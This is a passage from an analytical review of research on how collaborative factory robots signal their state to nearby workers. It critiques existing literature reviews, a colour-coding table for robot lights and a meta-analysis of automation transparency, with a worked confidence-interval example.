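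Only three of the 17 were operators, the people who worked alongside Baxter; the others were managers and maintenance staff. The operators' work also had little in common with the builder's. At one factory Baxter put stacks of medical cups into a bagging machine, and an operator came by periodically to pack the full bags. At another it loaded plastic tubes, and an operator refilled the supply and replaced full buckets. Operators also dealt with common faults. For people in such jobs, a projected path is probably less useful than a signal, visible from across the room, that shows that the robot has stopped and why.

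There is little published evidence about what information daily users ask for. Trinkwalder (2025) interviewed 27 employees and managers at a healthcare manufacturer in Germany, but the aim was to find out what makes people accept cobots and how acceptance affects the performance of the whole system. Dreger and colleagues asked two discussion groups what information they would need before a robot reached their workstation, but the groups were discussing a planned workflow. People may want different things from a robot they have only imagined than from one they have worked beside for a year. For example, they might ask for a full explanation of every movement and then switch the explanations off within a week.

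### What reviewers have counted

Pascher and colleagues' review shows that researchers have neglected coworkers, who share a robot's space but do a different job. Only six of the 77 papers reviewed were about coworkers rather than collaborators, who share the robot's task. Nearly all the papers studied one person with one robot. In a factory cell with two workers and two arms, people may also need to know whose bridge an arm is fetching, and studies of one person with one robot don't address questions like that.

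In one of the coworker experiments, Aubert and colleagues had a person and a robot take objects from the same bins. Small screens on the bins showed which one the robot would reach into next, but they did not significantly reduce the number of physical conflicts. A classification of signals by type and position does not show such a result, because it counts a display that failed the same as one that worked.

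Brief summaries can also make the evidence seem clearer than it is. Pascher and colleagues advise placing information close to where it applies, and cite the bracelet of lights that LeMasurier and colleagues put near a robot's gripper. But that experiment overall gave the advice little support, because on average people noticed signals on the robot's head just as well as those near the gripper.

Riener, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Communication*, looked for studies in which lights helped people understand a robot's operating state. They kept ten papers from the 3,388 records they found and sorted the signals into four states.

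| State | Studies | Colours used (number of studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 3 | Red (3) |
| Error | 3 | Red (3), orange (2), yellow (1) |
| Seeking interaction | 4 | Green (3), pink to red (1) |
| Not seeking interaction | 3 | Red (3) |

Red can therefore mean that a robot is stuck, that it is broken or that people should leave it alone. If the four states are equally likely and red fits three of them equally well, seeing a red light reduces a stranger's uncertainty only from 2 bits to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. In an experiment by Song and Yamada, people suggested that a fast red blink meant the robot had an error, was warning someone or was patrolling. Riener and colleagues also note that about 8% of Caucasian men have trouble telling red from green.

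None of the four states is "deciding", although the review includes two studies of a robot doing something close to it. Kobayashi and colleagues blinked a light on a robot's chest while it processed what someone had said. In a language game, people repeated themselves significantly less often with the light than without it. This is direct behavioural evidence for a stage display, with a proper comparison, but Riener and colleagues list the study under "not seeking interaction", where a reader interested in decisions could easily miss it. They also list CoBot's green progress bar under "seeking interaction", though CoBot asked for help with a blue light.

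The ten papers that Riener and colleagues reviewed can't show how often lights improve people's understanding. The reviewers excluded any paper without a finding on how lights improved understanding. Read strictly, that rule excludes every experiment in which lights made no difference. The reviewers also did not assess the quality of the studies they kept.

Liu, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *What Affects Human Decision Making in Human–Robot Collaboration?*, show most clearly how little of the research takes place at work. Of the 46 publications they reviewed, 28 reported laboratory studies, five used virtual environments and nine were themselves reviews. Only one study took place in a realistic setting. It had 47 participants and measured stress through heart-rate variability, but the reviewers list it under the robot's role, the operator's ability and stress, not under feedback or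 interfaces. They call for field studies to check laboratory findings.

The review names 24 factors that may affect people's decisions, including trust, robot errors and workspace design. It concludes that workload and the user interface are key. That ranking reflects how many studies examined each factor, not how much it matters. "Cognitive workload" was also one of the search terms, so workload was likely to rank near the top.

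Combining the reviews would not give a larger body of evidence either, because they overlap. Two of them include the experiment by LeMasurier and colleagues, and one of the 46 publications is the review of measures by Hopko and colleagues.

### Averaging the results

A meta-analysis combines the measured effects of several experiments into an average and estimates how much those effects vary. Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi did this for automation transparency, which means showing people the hidden workings of an automated system. In one analysis, she combined ten studies of task performance and could not conclude that transparency improves it on average. According to a summary of her talk for TorCHI, a Toronto group for research on people and computers, different ways of making a system transparent had led to contradictory results even in similar contexts.

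This doesn't mean that transparency has no effect. An invented example shows how ten studies can leave the matter open. Suppose that their effect sizes average *d* = 0.25, a small benefit, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between studies. If every study counts equally, the standard error is 0.5/√10 = 0.16, and the 95% confidence interval for the average is

0.25 ± 2.26 × 0.16, or from −0.11 to 0.61.

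The average could be zero or a respectable gain. A designer who is about to test one new display faces a much wider range, because her result will differ from the average as the others did:

0.25 ± 2.26 × 0.5 × √(1 + 1/10), or from −0.94 to 1.44.

She could reasonably expect anything from a large loss to a very large improvement. For her, the spread matters more than the average.

Reviewers who looked at the direction of results have been more optimistic. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* covers 17 experiments and reports an overall trend in favour of transparency, though the effects on awareness, workload and performance varied with the task and type of system. The two conclusions are compatible, since there can be a trend across several outcomes without a reliable average gain in one of them. But people in these experiments typically judged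 a system's proposals, supervised it or monitored it, which doesn't require keeping their hands clear of a moving arm.

*A Meta-Analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* reports that the variables in its sample raised trust in robots overall. It examines how trust depends on people making themselves vulnerable to a robot, so its average does not estimate the effect of displaying a robot's decision-process state. Even an average for such displays would combine warranted and unwarranted trust, unless the reviewers also recorded how reliable each robot was.

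Pooling results from different kinds of display causes a similar problem for performance. The hologram in the gaze-controlled block task sped people up, while the announcements in Biton and colleagues' tower task slowed them down. The average of those two results might be close to zero and would describe the effect of neither display. Reviewers would have to average each kind separately to find out which displays help, but ten studies split equally among displays of stage, inference, confidence, intent and reasons would leave two for each.
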